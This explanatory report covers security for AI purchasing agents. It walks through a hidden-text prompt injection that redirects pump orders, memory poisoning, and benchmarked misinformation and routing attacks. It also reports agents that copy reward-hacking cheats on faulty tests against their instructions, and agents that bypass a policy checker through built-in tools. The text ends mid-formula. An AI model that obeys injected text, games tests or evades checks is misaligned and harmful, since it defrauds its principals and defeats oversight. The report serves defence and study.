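Suppose another supplier's catalogue contains a line of white text on a white background that tells purchasing agents to enter a warehouse in Rotterdam as the delivery address for all pump orders. People do not see the line, but the buying agent reads it with the rest of the page. It then orders 200 pumps from company B at 40 euros each, for delivery to the attacker's warehouse.

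Company B sends a challenge, and the buying agent answers within 30 seconds with a valid signature, because it has the key. The registry lists the agent as active, with the right public key. An attestation report correctly shows the approved model, tools and system prompt. Hardware measurements would show the same, because the hidden line arrived as ordinary data and changed none of them. The order costs 8,000 euros, which is within the limit, so Company A pays and the attacker collects the pumps.

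Company A's attestation can't show that the catalogues, messages and search results its agent reads are safe, because they are different for every task and there is no approved version to compare them with. A hash could show company B exactly which text the agent had read, but not whether any of that text was meant to manipulate the agent.

The same is true of the agent's memory. Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026), in *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, examine OpenClaw, an open-source framework for agents that run continuously, keep long-term memories and can use a computer's files and programs. They point out that text planted in such a memory can influence an agent long after its original source has disappeared. If the buying agent has stored the Rotterdam address as a rule, next month's order will go there too, even if the supplier has cleaned up its catalogue. ATI's checks do not include memory,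 which has to keep changing to be useful.

The designers of these checks acknowledge the gap. Nguyen and Husain treat instructions hidden in data as a separate problem, and Microsoft states that its toolkit does not detect them. AIP, a draft standard for agent identity on the website of the internet standards body IETF (2026), lists preventing prompt injection as out of scope. It offers revocation instead, which shortens how long an attacker can use the agent.

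Revocation works better against a stolen key than against a steered agent. Someone has to notice a problem before they can revoke the key, and each of the steered agent's messages looks normal. A new key also doesn't fix the agent, because the false rule is still in its memory and it may read the same catalogue again.

The harm also depends on what the agent can access during the attack. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that receives an access token for email during one task and still has it during the next, which does not involve email. An attacker who steers the agent during the second task can send messages from the company's account. The toolkit does not withdraw such tokens between tasks. Company A can limit the damage by giving the agent short-lived tokens that each cover one task and by checking each action against rules, such as a list of the company's own delivery addresses.

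### How far false information from a valid agent travels

An attacker can register an agent of their own and mislead other agents by lying through the ordinary fields of the protocol, so they may not need to hide text in a catalogue. *How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark also headed *Agent-Canary-Mas*, measures how much harm this does. It gives the attacker one agent with valid credentials and ordinary rights. That agent can fill in only the fields that its role allows, such as its own description or the results it returns. The attacker cannot steal keys, break into computers or work with other attackers, and all the other agents are uncompromised.

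The benchmark contains 975 pairs of tasks from healthcare, finance, logistics, research and travel. The two tasks in a pair have the same goal, roles, tools and starting data, and differ only in one property that the attacker controls. A third of the pairs use A2A, a third ANP and a third BCS, a system from the Chinese company Ant Group that coordinates agents through a central service. Each task involves 3 to 11 participants, which run on OpenClaw. The researchers ran the whole set with each of three models, MiniMax-M3, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra, for a total of 5,850 runs.

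In one of the finance tasks, a coordinating agent must find out whether anyone has approved a batch of payments. The attacker rewrites its own description so that the coordinator asks it instead of the proper service. If the coordinator does, the attack has succeeded locally. A second agent then decides whether to prepare the payments, and it may believe the false answer or check it against the records. The attack causes harm only if it changes the final decision.

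Liu and colleagues therefore report two rates. The attack success rate is the share of completed pairs in which the attack succeeded locally. The consequence rate is the share of those local successes that changed the outcome. If 90 of 100 attacks succeed locally and 45 of those 90 change the outcome, the attack success rate is 90 per cent and the consequence rate is 50 per cent, while 45 per cent of all attacks changed the outcome. The table gives the range of averages across the three models.

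| Protocol | Attack success rate | Consequence rate |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | 97.6 to 99.9 per cent | 82.8 to 85.5 per cent |
| ANP | 87.3 to 91.6 per cent | 62.8 to 81.4 per cent |
| BCS | 72.2 to 90.5 per cent | 82.0 to 97.0 per cent |

Results varied widely around these averages, depending on the type of attack. When the attacker on ANP returned false content, it got past the first boundary in 89 to 97 per cent of cases, but only 7 to 19 per cent of these successes did harm. Later agents often rechecked the facts, asked for evidence or even wrote small programs to test what they had received. Attacks on routing, which change who receives a message or acts next, succeeded in only 48 to 67 per cent of cases on ANP and BCS, but 93 to 100 per cent of these successes did harm, because the task then followed a path with few further checks. A company that looked only at the attack success rate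 would give priority to defending against false content, although routing attacks did harm more often.

Some of the agents refused a request because it lacked a valid signature or access token. That helps against an impostor, but this attacker has valid credentials. Liu and colleagues note that such evidence proves where a message came from, but not whether its sender is authorized to approve a payment.

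They also tested a guard that adds a check, each time an agent is about to rely on a message, that the sender has authority for that particular use. The guard first compares identity, permissions, route and age with the task, and passes unclear cases to a language model. It can reject a message or let an agent read it without acting on it. In 195 finance pairs with MiniMax-M3, the average attack success rate fell from 86.1 to 53.8 per cent and the consequence rate from 65.5 to 31.2 per cent. The share of pairs that completed fell from about 99.8 to 95.1 per cent. The guard blocked every routing attack on BCS, where all messages pass through the central service. On ANP, which has no central point of this kind, it halved the success rate of routing attacks, but every attack that still succeeded did harm.

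After an attack, company A will want to know which agent caused it. Liu and colleagues gave a language model the records of harmful runs and asked it to name the culprit. The score combined how many culprits the model found with how many of its identifications were correct. With the protocols' own logs, it scored 29.7 per cent on average and zero on ANP, although ANP authenticates every call. The logs showed which agent had called which, but not which agent had used which answer to make the decision. When the researchers added records of those links, the score rose to 95.5 per cent.

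The researchers designed the attacks for these tasks, so the rates do not show how often real participants attempt such attacks or succeed. The payments and bookings were simulated. The same model that ran the agents also judged any results that needed interpretation, so the judge and the agents may fail in the same ways. The differences between protocols partly reflect the particular software that the team used for each one.

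### Cheating that spreads between agents

In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, the attacker sends false information. An agent can also mislead others by breaking a rule where they can see it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automatic check.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem. One of the visible tests had a wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed it. The agents had instructions not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and report any task they could not complete. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the test as faulty. A cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer to pass the test.

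Most of the experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, the agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code. A program marked each entry as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw a cheating entry marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68 per cent of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. Whatever the label, the record still contained working code that passed the test. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. After a warning in the team chat,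 20 per cent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label in the record, compared with 82 per cent when it was shown as accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated in 44 per cent of cases, and other agents in 2 per cent. The spread depended heavily on the task. The networks worked on two problems, and on the second all 3,055 submissions followed the rule. The spread also depended on the model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

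All these agents were intact, which matters for company A's threat model. They ran released models, and their instructions forbade the cheat. A signature on each entry in the record would have shown who wrote it, and attestation would have confirmed that each agent was running the approved model and prompt, but neither would have stopped an agent from copying what it saw. Suppose the buying agents of several companies share a record of past deals. One agent has a limit of 10,000 euros and wants 300 pumps that cost 12,000 euros in total, so it splits the order in two, against its instructions. If the record shows both orders as accepted, other agents may do the same. Vaid tested only programming problems, so this possibility still needs to be tested.

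The experiments provide less evidence about deliberate attacks. In most of them, Vaid planted the first cheat, much as an attacker might place an entry in a shared record. But the planted cheat gave the other agents something they were already trying to get, a passing result that no honest program could achieve. An attacker who wants pumps sent to the wrong warehouse can't offer them a similar reward.

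The planted cheats also contained no persuasion and did not adapt. When Vaid had the cheater recommend its method in the team chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without the message. Agents copied a cheat in 48 of 84 cases when another agent had written it, but in only 11 of 84 when the experimenters had. An attacker who writes the bait by hand might therefore do worse than these figures suggest, and one who has an agent write many versions and keeps the most successful might do better, though Vaid tested neither approach.

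## Rogue operators of agents: policy checks on each action

A rogue operator is someone who misuses control that they legitimately have. Suppose the purchasing manager who runs company A's buying agent tells it to buy pumps from a friend's firm at 50 euros each, although company B charges 40. The agent passes both the handshake and attestation because it is registered, has the right key and runs the model and instructions that the manager approved.

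A signature on the order makes it possible to trace the order afterwards to company A's agent, and so to the person in charge of it, but doesn't show that company A wanted the order. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a design for carrying security rules from one part of an agent system to the next, therefore checks separately whether the signature is valid, whether the signer may act in this role, and whether the rules allow this particular step. The last check is policy validation, which tests each requested action against written rules.

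Policy validation restrains the manager only if someone else controls the rules and the server that applies them. Company A could give both jobs to its finance department. If company A's directors are dishonest, its internal rules don't protect anyone outside the company. Company B then needs its own rules for the orders it accepts, such as a limit on unpaid orders from a new customer.

### Why the check runs on a separate server

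*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a policy checker that sits between an agent and its tools. When the buying agent tries to place an order, the checker allows or refuses the request before the order goes through. The rules are on a server for which the agent has no passwords or keys, so it can't raise its own limit to 100,000 euros even if the manager tells it to. The manager can't raise the limit either, as long as only the finance department has the login.

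The agent must also be unable to bypass the checker. Kodathala tested two agent programs that had built-in tools for running commands, opening files and fetching web pages. With those tools switched on, the model carried out the sensitive action through them and never contacted the checker. Kodathala offers three remedies. The weakest is a program that searches the agent's settings for such tools. A stronger one is to put the agent on a network whose only outside connection is to the checker. The strongest is to keep the passwords for outside services on the checker, which adds them only to requests it has approved.

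Company A should likewise give its signing key to the checker, not the agent, and have the checker sign only orders that pass. An order that skips the checker then arrives at company B unsigned. If the agent had the key, it could sign an order and send it by another route, and company B would find the signature valid.

The aiAuthZ checker also links every action to a person. Each user has a secret key, which their software uses to compute a tag for each message. The tag covers the user's name, the session, a hash of the message, the time and a random value that works only once. The agent must name the latest verified message with every request, and the checker applies the rules for the user who sent that message. So if a line in a catalogue is labelled as coming from the finance director, it doesn't give the agent the director's rights.

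Kodathala tested this on nine cases based on a published study of agents that went wrong. The full design stopped all nine. A version that had rules for actions but didn't check the user stopped four. It missed the other five because in each one a stranger used a tool that the owner was allowed to use.

In another experiment, Kodathala tried eight attacks on 15 language models. Among the 14 models with complete results, refusal rates ranged from 38 to 100 per cent. With the checker in place, no dangerous requests went through on any model. Kodathala points out that this follows from the rules, since every attack needed a tool that the user's role did not allow.

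The purchasing manager, however, is a verified user whose role does allow orders. Kodathala explicitly excludes harm done by an authorised owner acting within their rights. Against a rogue operator, the identity check only establishes who is responsible, and does so imperfectly. The checker has a copy of each user's secret key, so whoever runs it could produce a tag in the manager's name. The manager could then blame the finance department for a suspicious order, and an outsider could not tell from the tag who was lying. Signatures made with a private key that only the manager has would settle the dispute, but they would require more key management and make checks slightly slower.

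### What the check reads

The aiAuthZ checker tests the user's role, the details of the request, and how often the agent has used the tool, always in that order. Company A could use the same sequence for its pump orders. The checker would first check whether this manager may place orders at all. It would then compare the total with the limit and confirm that the supplier and delivery address are on approved lists. Finally, it would count the day's orders.

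An approved list would stop the order to the friend's firm, unless the manager can add names. It would also stop the order to company B, because the two companies have never traded. Kodathala tested this kind of check in a simulated bank, where a list of known payees blocked all seven requests that would have served the attacker. The list also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100 to 80 per cent. The attack had failed against both models tested without the list, so in this test the list did more harm than good.

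The result also depends on who supplies the information that the rules use. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), a conceptual design without measurements, proposes basing permission only on facts that someone other than the agent has vouched for. The agent's reports about itself may make a rule stricter but never looser. In Goujon's example, an agent that sets discounts also reports how well its plan fits the company's goals. A low score reduces the discount it may give, a high score never increases it, and a missing score counts as low. By the same principle, the buying agent could not raise its limit by describing an order as urgent, and company A would take the price from company B's signed quote instead of the agent's summary of it.

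A checker can also ask a person to decide. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for whether limits on authority still hold when agents pass on tasks, includes a defence that turns the user's request into one rule for each tool. Each rule allows the tool, allows it only after the user approves, or forbids it. If it is unclear whether an action falls within the request, the checker asks for confirmation. This protects an honest user whose agents go beyond the request, but it does not protect against the purchasing manager, because the rules come from the manager's own request.

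### One large order split into several

The table shows what a limit of 10,000 euros per order does to three attempts to buy pumps at 40 euros each.

| Attempt | What the checker computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One order for 200 pumps | 8,000 euros | Passes |
| One order for 600 pumps | 24,000 euros | Refused |
| Three orders for 200 pumps each | 8,000 euros, three times | All three pass |

The last two attempts buy the same pumps for the same money, but the checker treats them differently because it tests each order without any record of earlier ones. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, points out that common policy engines work this way by design, although agents can do harm through a series of actions that are each permitted.

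To catch the split order, company A can apply a second rule to the running total:

*S + q × p ≤ L*

Here *S* is the total value of company A's orders so far this month, *q* the quantity, *p* the unit price and *L* the monthly limit. With a limit of 20,000 euros, the first order brings the total to 8,000 and the second to 16,000. The checker refuses the third order because it would bring the total to 24,000.

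The total has to cover all of company A's agents and suppliers, or the manager can spread the orders among them. The checker also has to approve each order and add it to the total in a single step. Otherwise, if two 8,000-euro orders arrive together when the total is 8,000 euros, the checker may compute a total of 16,000 for each and approve both, bringing the actual total to 24,000. Goujon requires this single step for all quotas. The rule slows the spending but doesn't stop it, because the manager can still place the refused order the next month. Up to 240,000 euros could leave the company over a year.

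Running totals work for money because amounts can be added, but other harmful combinations of actions have no total to check. Suppose company B tells the buying agent in confidence that its pumps cost 40 euros, and the agent then asks a rival whether it can supply pumps for less than 40 euros. Each step is within the rules, yet the rival learns company B's price. Tallam's design keeps a record of each session, so a rule can forbid an agent from sending messages outside the company after it has read something confidential. But somebody has to anticipate the dangerous combination to write the rule, and this rule would also stop the agent from asking honest questions.

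Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, study agents that handle trade documents shared between companies. They think combinations of permitted actions are probably the most important threat their design leaves open, because planning agents break goals into steps. They suggest a budget for sensitive data in each session, but have not designed one.

### Delegation that can only narrow authority

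A rogue operator can also try to get around a limit by having one agent pass the work to another with greater powers. The checker can prevent this by enforcing, along the whole chain, the rule that an agent may pass on only permissions it has itself. In Tallam's design, an agent has only the unexpired permissions that appear in every permission set along the chain. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, extend the idea to budgets and memory, which can only shrink along the chain, while requirements for human approval accumulate.

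Suppose company A's buying agent passes part of its work to a sourcing agent, which passes the order to an ordering agent from another software supplier.

| Agent | Permissions | Limit per order | Approval needed from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying agent | Read catalogues, request quotes, place orders | 10,000 euros | Finance, for new suppliers |
| Sourcing agent | Request quotes, place orders | 5,000 euros | An engineer |
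| Ordering agent, by its own settings | Place orders, pay invoices | 20,000 euros | Nobody |
| Ordering agent, within this chain | Place orders | 5,000 euros | Finance, for new suppliers, and an engineer |

The ordering agent can't pay invoices for company A, because neither of the agents before it could. Its limit in this chain is the smallest of the three agents' limits, so the checker refuses the 8,000-euro order for 200 pumps. The buying agent could have placed that order itself. According to Tallam, existing policy engines usually consider only one member of a chain, most often the latest caller. An engine that considers only the latest caller would apply the ordering agent's own limit and allow an order for 20,000 euros.

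Limits also have to apply to the agents' combined total. If the buying agent has a limit of 10,000 euros and gives four helpers a budget of 5,000 each, every helper is within that limit, but together they can spend 20,000.

The checker narrows authority at each step, but it starts from whatever the first grant allows. As *CONTINUITY* explains, an attacker with a key that can issue first grants can make one that is far too broad. A stolen key from a later component does less harm, because the thief can sign only that component's output and can't start a new chain. A purchasing manager who sets the buying agent's first limit can make it too high without stealing a key. If the manager sets it to 100,000 euros, every later agent can stay within its share even though the original limit was wrong, so somebody else at company A has to set it.

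Limiting the information that reaches a helper agent is harder than limiting its permissions. Lee and Lee propose that a document's owner should set a ceiling on what a partner's helper agents may read. In their example, a helper may read the product code and country on a certificate of origin, but not the name of the company receiving the goods. However, if the main agent learns something the helper may not read, it can paste that information into the helper's instructions, and the checker cannot stop it because there is no request to refuse. Lee and Lee acknowledge this gap, and they have not yet tested the ceiling.

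Once company A discovers what the manager has done, it needs to quickly end the authority of every agent in the chain. Lee and Lee found that checking for revocation before each tool call added about 20 milliseconds per call, or one second over a 50-step plan. Reusing each decision for five seconds removed almost all of the delay, but the software then approved 99 more requests after revocation, and 591 when it reused decisions for 30 seconds. As with the handshake, a fresh check for each order avoids these late approvals.

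### Rules that outsiders can only tighten

To learn from attacks on other companies, a company may let an outsider, such as a security firm, send updates to its policy rules. The outsider can then influence the policy, and so can an attacker who steals the outsider's key. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes an open-source system that limits the damage by letting outside recommendations make a policy stricter but not looser.

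KYA (Know Your Agents) gives each agent a risk score of up to 100. Features such as handling personal data add points, and agents with high scores need more human review. The policy sets how many points each feature adds, and higher values are stricter. The platform sets a default *W₀* for each feature, and a company using the platform may choose its own value *u* only if *u ≥ W₀*.

An outside recommendation must pass four tests, which Quadri calls gates. It must have a valid signature, it must not have expired, it must not loosen the policy, and an operator at the company must approve it. The company can list settings for which the software applies recommendations automatically, but those recommendations must still pass the first three tests.

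In Quadri's example, the default for personal data is 12 points, and company A has raised its value to 30. A thief with a stolen recommendation key could sign a recommendation of 10, but the software would refuse it. A recommendation of 60 would pass the first three tests. If an operator approved it, or the setting was on the automatic list, many more agents would need human review, and company A's orders might wait for days. The thief can therefore disrupt the company's work but can't switch off the protection the platform requires.

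Quadri is less clear about a recommendation of 20. The proof assumes that the software keeps the higher of the old and new values, so the company's value would stay at 30. But Quadri also describes the test as refusing values below the platform's default of 12, and 20 would pass that test. Software that checked only this and then overwrote the old value would let a thief undo the company's stricter choice. In Quadri's tests, the four gates refused all 1,200 inputs designed to fail them, which confirms that each gate does its basic job. The inputs did not include attempts to get around the gates.

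A stricter rule is also not always safer. Suppose company A applied the same principle to its list of approved suppliers, so that outsiders could remove names but not add any. A thief could remove every pump maker except one, which would then get all the orders at whatever price it asked. Recommendations that remove choices therefore need human approval as much as those that add them.

Quadri's rule does not stop the platform's administrator from lowering the default, or a company's operator from knowingly approving a harmful recommendation. Quadri leaves both to other controls.

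### Malicious rules with valid signatures

If the purchasing manager is allowed to sign rules, the manager can sign a new one that exempts the friend's firm from the limit of 10,000 euros. The checker verifies the signature, applies the rule correctly and lets the orders through. Goujon calls this kind of attacker a "co-signing insider" and rates none of the design's six main countermeasures as strong against this kind of attacker. The remaining protection comes from dividing the work among several people.

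Goujon's design uses five keys, each held by a different person or system, to sign the rules, the checker's decisions, the permits that agents present, the logs, and the record of the facts behind each decision. A person who signs a malicious rule therefore can't also rewrite the log of what the rule allowed. This makes the misuse easier to discover but doesn't prevent it.

To prevent this, Goujon requires two people other than the author to approve any change that loosens a rule. Either approver can tighten a rule alone, with immediate effect, because the company may need to stop its agents within minutes in an emergency. The purchasing manager would then need an accomplice to exempt the friend's firm. But if the manager was one of the two approvers, they could still block company B's orders alone.

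Requiring two approvals fails if both people are dishonest, or if one approves whatever the other sends. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of controls for protecting AI models, includes guidance from the US standards agency NIST to consider rotating the duty among several people, so that a dishonest employee can't always count on the same partner. Rotation helps little in a small company where only two people understand the rules. NIST also advises organisations to consider the risk of waiting for a second person when safety requires an immediate response.

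The division of keys also depends on the server that makes the decisions. Goujon acknowledges that an attacker who takes over that server alone can widen what agents may do. An honest company can at least watch for a warning sign that Goujon describes, a checker that never refuses anything. This may mean that all requests are proper or that the rules no longer restrict anything.

### Drafts that mislead an honest approver

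Both approvers may be honest and still sign a harmful rule because they misunderstand it. The risk grows when AI agents draft the rules. In Lee and Lee's design, an agent can propose a policy but has no access to the system that publishes it, and the policy takes effect only if a person approves it. The agent can still influence what that person approves, and an attacker may have planted instructions in the data the agent reads, such as in a database column name.

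The draft might leave every rule unchanged. Suppose company A's agents can order from "class 1" suppliers without approval, and the draft moves the friend's firm from class 3 to class 1. An approver who compares the old and new rules finds no difference, and the change of class looks like a routine correction.

Lee and Lee tested changes like this on a policy for certificates of origin. They prepared 90 single edits and compared which of 344,512 possible requests the policy allowed before and after each one. Seventy-five edits changed what agents could do or what duties they had. Six of these changed only the sensitivity class of a field, for example by moving the receiving company's name from the class for identities to the class for public facts. That kind of move allowed 80 requests that the policy had refused, and the duty to hide identities no longer covered the field.

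A program that checked the policy's text for risky changes missed all six changes of class, because the text had not changed. When Lee and Lee applied its conditions literally, it also missed 33 of the 69 harmful changes to the text. When they set it to flag anything that might relax a rule, it caught all 69, but it also flagged all 15 edits that had no effect. To catch the six changes of class as well, it had to treat every such change as a change to the policy.

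Lee and Lee send flagged drafts to two approvers and limit how many each person may review in a given period. The approval contains a hash of the exact draft, so nobody can alter the text afterwards. The hash does not help if the approver's screen shows something different from what the software will read. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of the Agent Payments Protocol, describes a similar attack, in which the user approves a harmless decoy while the device signs another payment.

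More warnings also give the approvers more work. In an earlier set of 380 drafts, about three quarters of which were attacks, flagging every change of class and similar edits raised the share sent for human review from 37 to 71 per cent. Lee and Lee calculate that the share would be only about 3 per cent if 99 per cent of drafts were harmless and few of those changed a class.

They did not measure how often the approvers would notice the trick. In the best-known attempt to measure this for software code, researchers sent harmful changes to reviewers who had not agreed to take part, and then withdrew the study. Company A can count the dangerous drafts that reach its approvers, but without such a figure it cannot estimate how many they will stop.

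### Why no rule separates collusion from honest trade

Suppose the purchasing manager and a salesperson at company B agree by phone on a price of 48 euros per pump and plan to split the extra 1,600 euros on an order of 200. Company B signs the quote, the buying agent signs the order, and the total of 9,600 euros is within the limit. Suppose instead that steel has become more expensive and 48 euros is company B's honest price. The agents send the same messages in both cases, with the same quantity, price and delivery address.

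A policy rule can be written as a function *f* that takes the information *x* available to the checker and returns a verdict. If the honest order and the collusive order give the checker the same information, then

*x(honest) = x(collusive)*, and therefore *f(x(honest)) = f(x(collusive))*.

The checker must allow both or refuse both. A more complicated rule doesn't change this, and neither does an AI reviewer that reads the same information. If the checker refuses some orders at random, it refuses both kinds at the same rate.

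Company A could lower the highest price it accepts to 45 euros. The checker would then reject both the collusive order at 48 euros and the honest one. But the manager and the salesperson could still agree on 45 euros and share 1,000 euros instead of 1,600. An honest supplier whose costs had risen to 46 euros could no longer sell to company A.

More information helps only if it differs between the two cases. Company A could require quotes from three pump makers. If the other two are honest and offer 40 euros, company B's price of 48 euros stands out. If they belong to the same ring, they can quote 49 and 50 euros and make company B look cheap. A steel price published by an independent source is harder for the ring to control, but steel is only part of what a pump costs to make.

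Records of many orders may show that the same few suppliers take turns winning. Honest suppliers can produce the same pattern if each stops bidding when its factory is full. The evidence that would prove collusion, such as the phone call or a payment to the manager's bank account, never passes through the agents. Lee and Lee leave collusion between companies out of their threat model.

A rule can still limit how much the colluders take. The 10,000-euro limit per order caps the overpayment on 200 pumps at 2,000 euros. Under the 20,000-euro monthly limit, the manager can place two such orders and cost company A 4,000 euros a month. If the manager orders pumps that nobody needs, the loss can reach the full 20,000 euros.

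## Rogue operators of the registry: replication, monitoring and audits

Company A's finance department can stop the purchasing manager from raising a spending limit, but it doesn't control the registry, which a third company runs. A dishonest registry administrator can cut off an honest agent, or let in one that company B has blocked, even when both companies' software works correctly.

SAGA, a registry design from Northeastern University, assumes that the registry is honest. A team that included some of its designers later attacked it from the inside.

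### How SAGA puts two agents in touch

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) calls the registry the Provider. The Provider stores user and agent records and decides which agent may contact which. A user registers with an email address and a passphrase, and an outside identity service confirms that a real person is behind the account. Only users can register agents, so an agent cannot register copies of itself.

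For each agent, the user writes a contact policy, which lists who may contact the agent and how many one-time keys each of them may have. A one-time key is the public half of a key pair that the user creates in advance, and the agent keeps the secret half. Company B's policy for its sales agent might look like this:

| Who wants to contact the sales agent | One-time keys allowed |
|---|---|
| Company A's buying agent | 15 |
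| Any other agent of company A | 5 |
| Anyone else | None |

If several rules match, the most specific one applies. The buying agent then makes contact in five steps:

1. It asks the Provider for the sales agent's contact details.
2. The Provider checks the policy and how many keys the buying agent has left. If both allow contact, it sends the sales agent's address, its public keys and a single one-time key, and lowers the count by one.
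3. The buying agent checks that company B's user signed these details. It then connects directly to the sales agent and presents the one-time key.
4. The two agents compute a shared secret, which the sales agent uses to encrypt an access token. The token contains the buying agent's public key, an expiry time and a maximum number of requests.
5. The buying agent attaches the token to its messages. When the token runs out, it has to ask the Provider for another one-time key.

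The shared secret comes from a method called Diffie-Hellman. The sales agent has a secret number *x* and the buying agent has a secret number *y*. Their public keys are *gˣ* and *gʸ*, computed with a public number *g* in a kind of arithmetic that is hard to reverse. Each agent raises the other's public key to the power of its own secret, and both get the same result:

*(gʸ)ˣ = (gˣ)ʸ = gˣʸ*

The Provider knows only *gˣ* and *gʸ*, and nobody has a practical way to compute *gˣʸ* from them. It therefore can't read the token, and the orders travel between the agents over an encrypted connection that bypasses the Provider.

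The Provider also can't replace company B's key with its own if the certificate authority is independent, because company B's user signs the agent's keys and the authority vouches for the user's key. In the version that Syros and colleagues tested, the authority was part of the Provider, so an intruder who controlled both could have certified a false key.

*SAGA*'s threat model assumes that the Provider follows the rules, though it may look at who contacts whom, and that nobody tampers with its records. The 2026 conference slides on *SAGA* by Syros, Suri and colleagues add formal proofs that the protocol resists an attacker who can intercept or forge any network message. These proofs don't cover a Provider that breaks its own rules.

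### Six classes of attack from inside the Provider

Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026) study that attacker in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*. They divide the Provider into a protocol manager that handles requests, an access control engine that applies the contact policies, and a database. Each part runs as several copies so that the service survives crashes. The attacker controls a minority of the copies, including the leader, which the others follow. The researchers carried out 16 attacks, which fall into six classes.

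| Class of attack | Number carried out | Example for the pump order |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a user out | 2 | The Provider changes company B's passphrase during registration, so company B can never log in |
| Hiding who owns an agent | 1 | The Provider skips the identity check for a fraudulent pump maker, whose agents nobody can then trace |
| Taking private data | 2 | The Provider copies company B's email address and passphrase |
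| Blocking a user's control over its agents | 2 | Company B revokes its sales agent, and the Provider confirms this but does nothing |
| Allowing forbidden contact | 4 | The Provider gives a blocked agent all of the sales agent's one-time keys at once |
| Blocking permitted contact | 5 | The Provider deletes the one-time keys, so the buying agent can't reach the sales agent |

Repairing the Provider doesn't undo all the damage from an attack. SAGA allows one account per person, so a corrupted registration can still keep a user out. A blocked agent that has already received one-time keys can try to open new sessions without asking the Provider again. If the Provider also skipped the identity check for that agent's owner, company B can't find out who the owner is.

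Laws and colleagues ran the attacks on their own installation. For the database attacks, they placed a program in front of an honest database that altered its incoming and outgoing messages. The attacks show what a dishonest Provider can do, but not how often real Providers are dishonest.

Other registries also depend on their operators, as SAGA does. *OpenAgenet* (2026) describes a registry with a central "root platform" and lists similar powers for a compromised root, which could alter records before publication, forge proofs that it had published them, or stop updates from spreading. A registry that also rates trust could give a bad supplier a high score.

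### Why four copies survive one dishonest copy

SAGA's ordinary registry copies use Raft, in which a leader decides the order of changes and the other copies store what it sends. With 2*f* + 1 copies, the service keeps working if up to *f* of them crash. But Raft treats every running copy as honest, so a dishonest leader can make the others store a false contact policy.

The first defence, SAGA-BFT, uses Byzantine replication, which keeps the registry working correctly even if some of its copies are run dishonestly. To tolerate *f* such copies, it needs 3*f* + 1 in total.

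To see why, let *n* be the number of copies. Dishonest copies may never answer, so the service has to be able to decide after hearing from *n − f* copies. Any two groups of that size must also have an honest copy in common. Otherwise the dishonest copies could tell one group that company B has blocked an agent and tell the other that it hasn't, and each group would reach its own decision. Two groups of *n − f* copies share at least

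*2(n − f) − n = n − 2f*

copies. Up to *f* of the shared copies may be dishonest, so *n − 2f* must be at least *f* + 1, which gives *n ≥ 3f + 1*.

If one of four copies is dishonest, the service waits for three answers. Any two groups of three share at least two copies, so they share at least one honest copy. With only three copies, the service could wait for at most two answers, and two groups of two might share only the dishonest copy.

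As long as no more than *f* copies are dishonest, this prevents every attack in the table except those that take private data. But if the registry company runs all four copies, a dishonest director controls all four. Companies A and B would therefore need copies run by separate organisations, such as the registry company, a trade association and two large customers. The copies should also not all have the same weakness, or one intruder could break into several of them.

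### Monitoring the Provider from the same data centre

Byzantine replication prevents attacks, whereas monitoring detects them afterwards. In SAGA-MON, the cloud company that hosts the Provider runs a monitor. A trusted program records every request and response before the Provider's software can interfere, and the monitor reads the database's files directly from disk. Each request has an identifier that links it to the resulting database change.

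The monitor keeps its own model of what the database should contain and raises an alarm in four situations:

- The Provider reports success, but the database doesn't change, as when it ignores company B's revocation.
- The database changes although nobody asked for it.
- The change differs from the request.
- The Provider allows contact that the policy forbids, or refuses contact that it allows.

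A legitimate change can reach the database slightly late, so the monitor waits a fixed time before treating a change as missing. Too short a wait causes false alarms, while too long a wait gives attacks more time to do harm. Laws and colleagues calculate the waiting time from typical network delays and used 100 milliseconds in their test.

In that test, a dishonest Provider attacked 30 per cent of requests, and the monitor detected every attack after a short delay. But only the protocol manager and access control engine were dishonest. The monitor got the database's contents through ordinary queries instead of reading the disk, and a dishonest database could have answered those queries falsely. The test therefore gives no evidence about whether the monitor would detect a dishonest database.

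Monitoring moves trust from the registry company to whoever runs the monitor. If the registry company runs its own monitor, a rogue administrator with enough access can switch it off.

### Audits by the registry's customers

Customers can test the Provider without its help. In SAGA-AUD, an auditor sends requests for which it already knows the right answer. Each round has four checks:

1. The auditor tries to register a user with invalid credentials, which the Provider should reject.
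2. It registers an agent, revokes it and then tries to reach it, which should fail.
3. It registers two agents whose policies forbid contact and has one try to reach the other, which should also fail.
4. It registers two agents whose policies allow contact and does the same, which should work.

One wrong answer shows that something is broken, but the auditor can't always tell whether the fault is in the database or in the software in front of it.

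Detection time depends on how often the Provider cheats. Let *a* be the share of requests the Provider attacks, *q* the probability that an attacked check detects the attack, *m* the number of checks per round and *d* the time between rounds.

A single check finds an attack with probability *aq* and finds nothing with probability 1 − *aq*. If the checks are independent, all *m* of them find nothing with probability (1 − *aq*)ᵐ. A round therefore detects the Provider with probability

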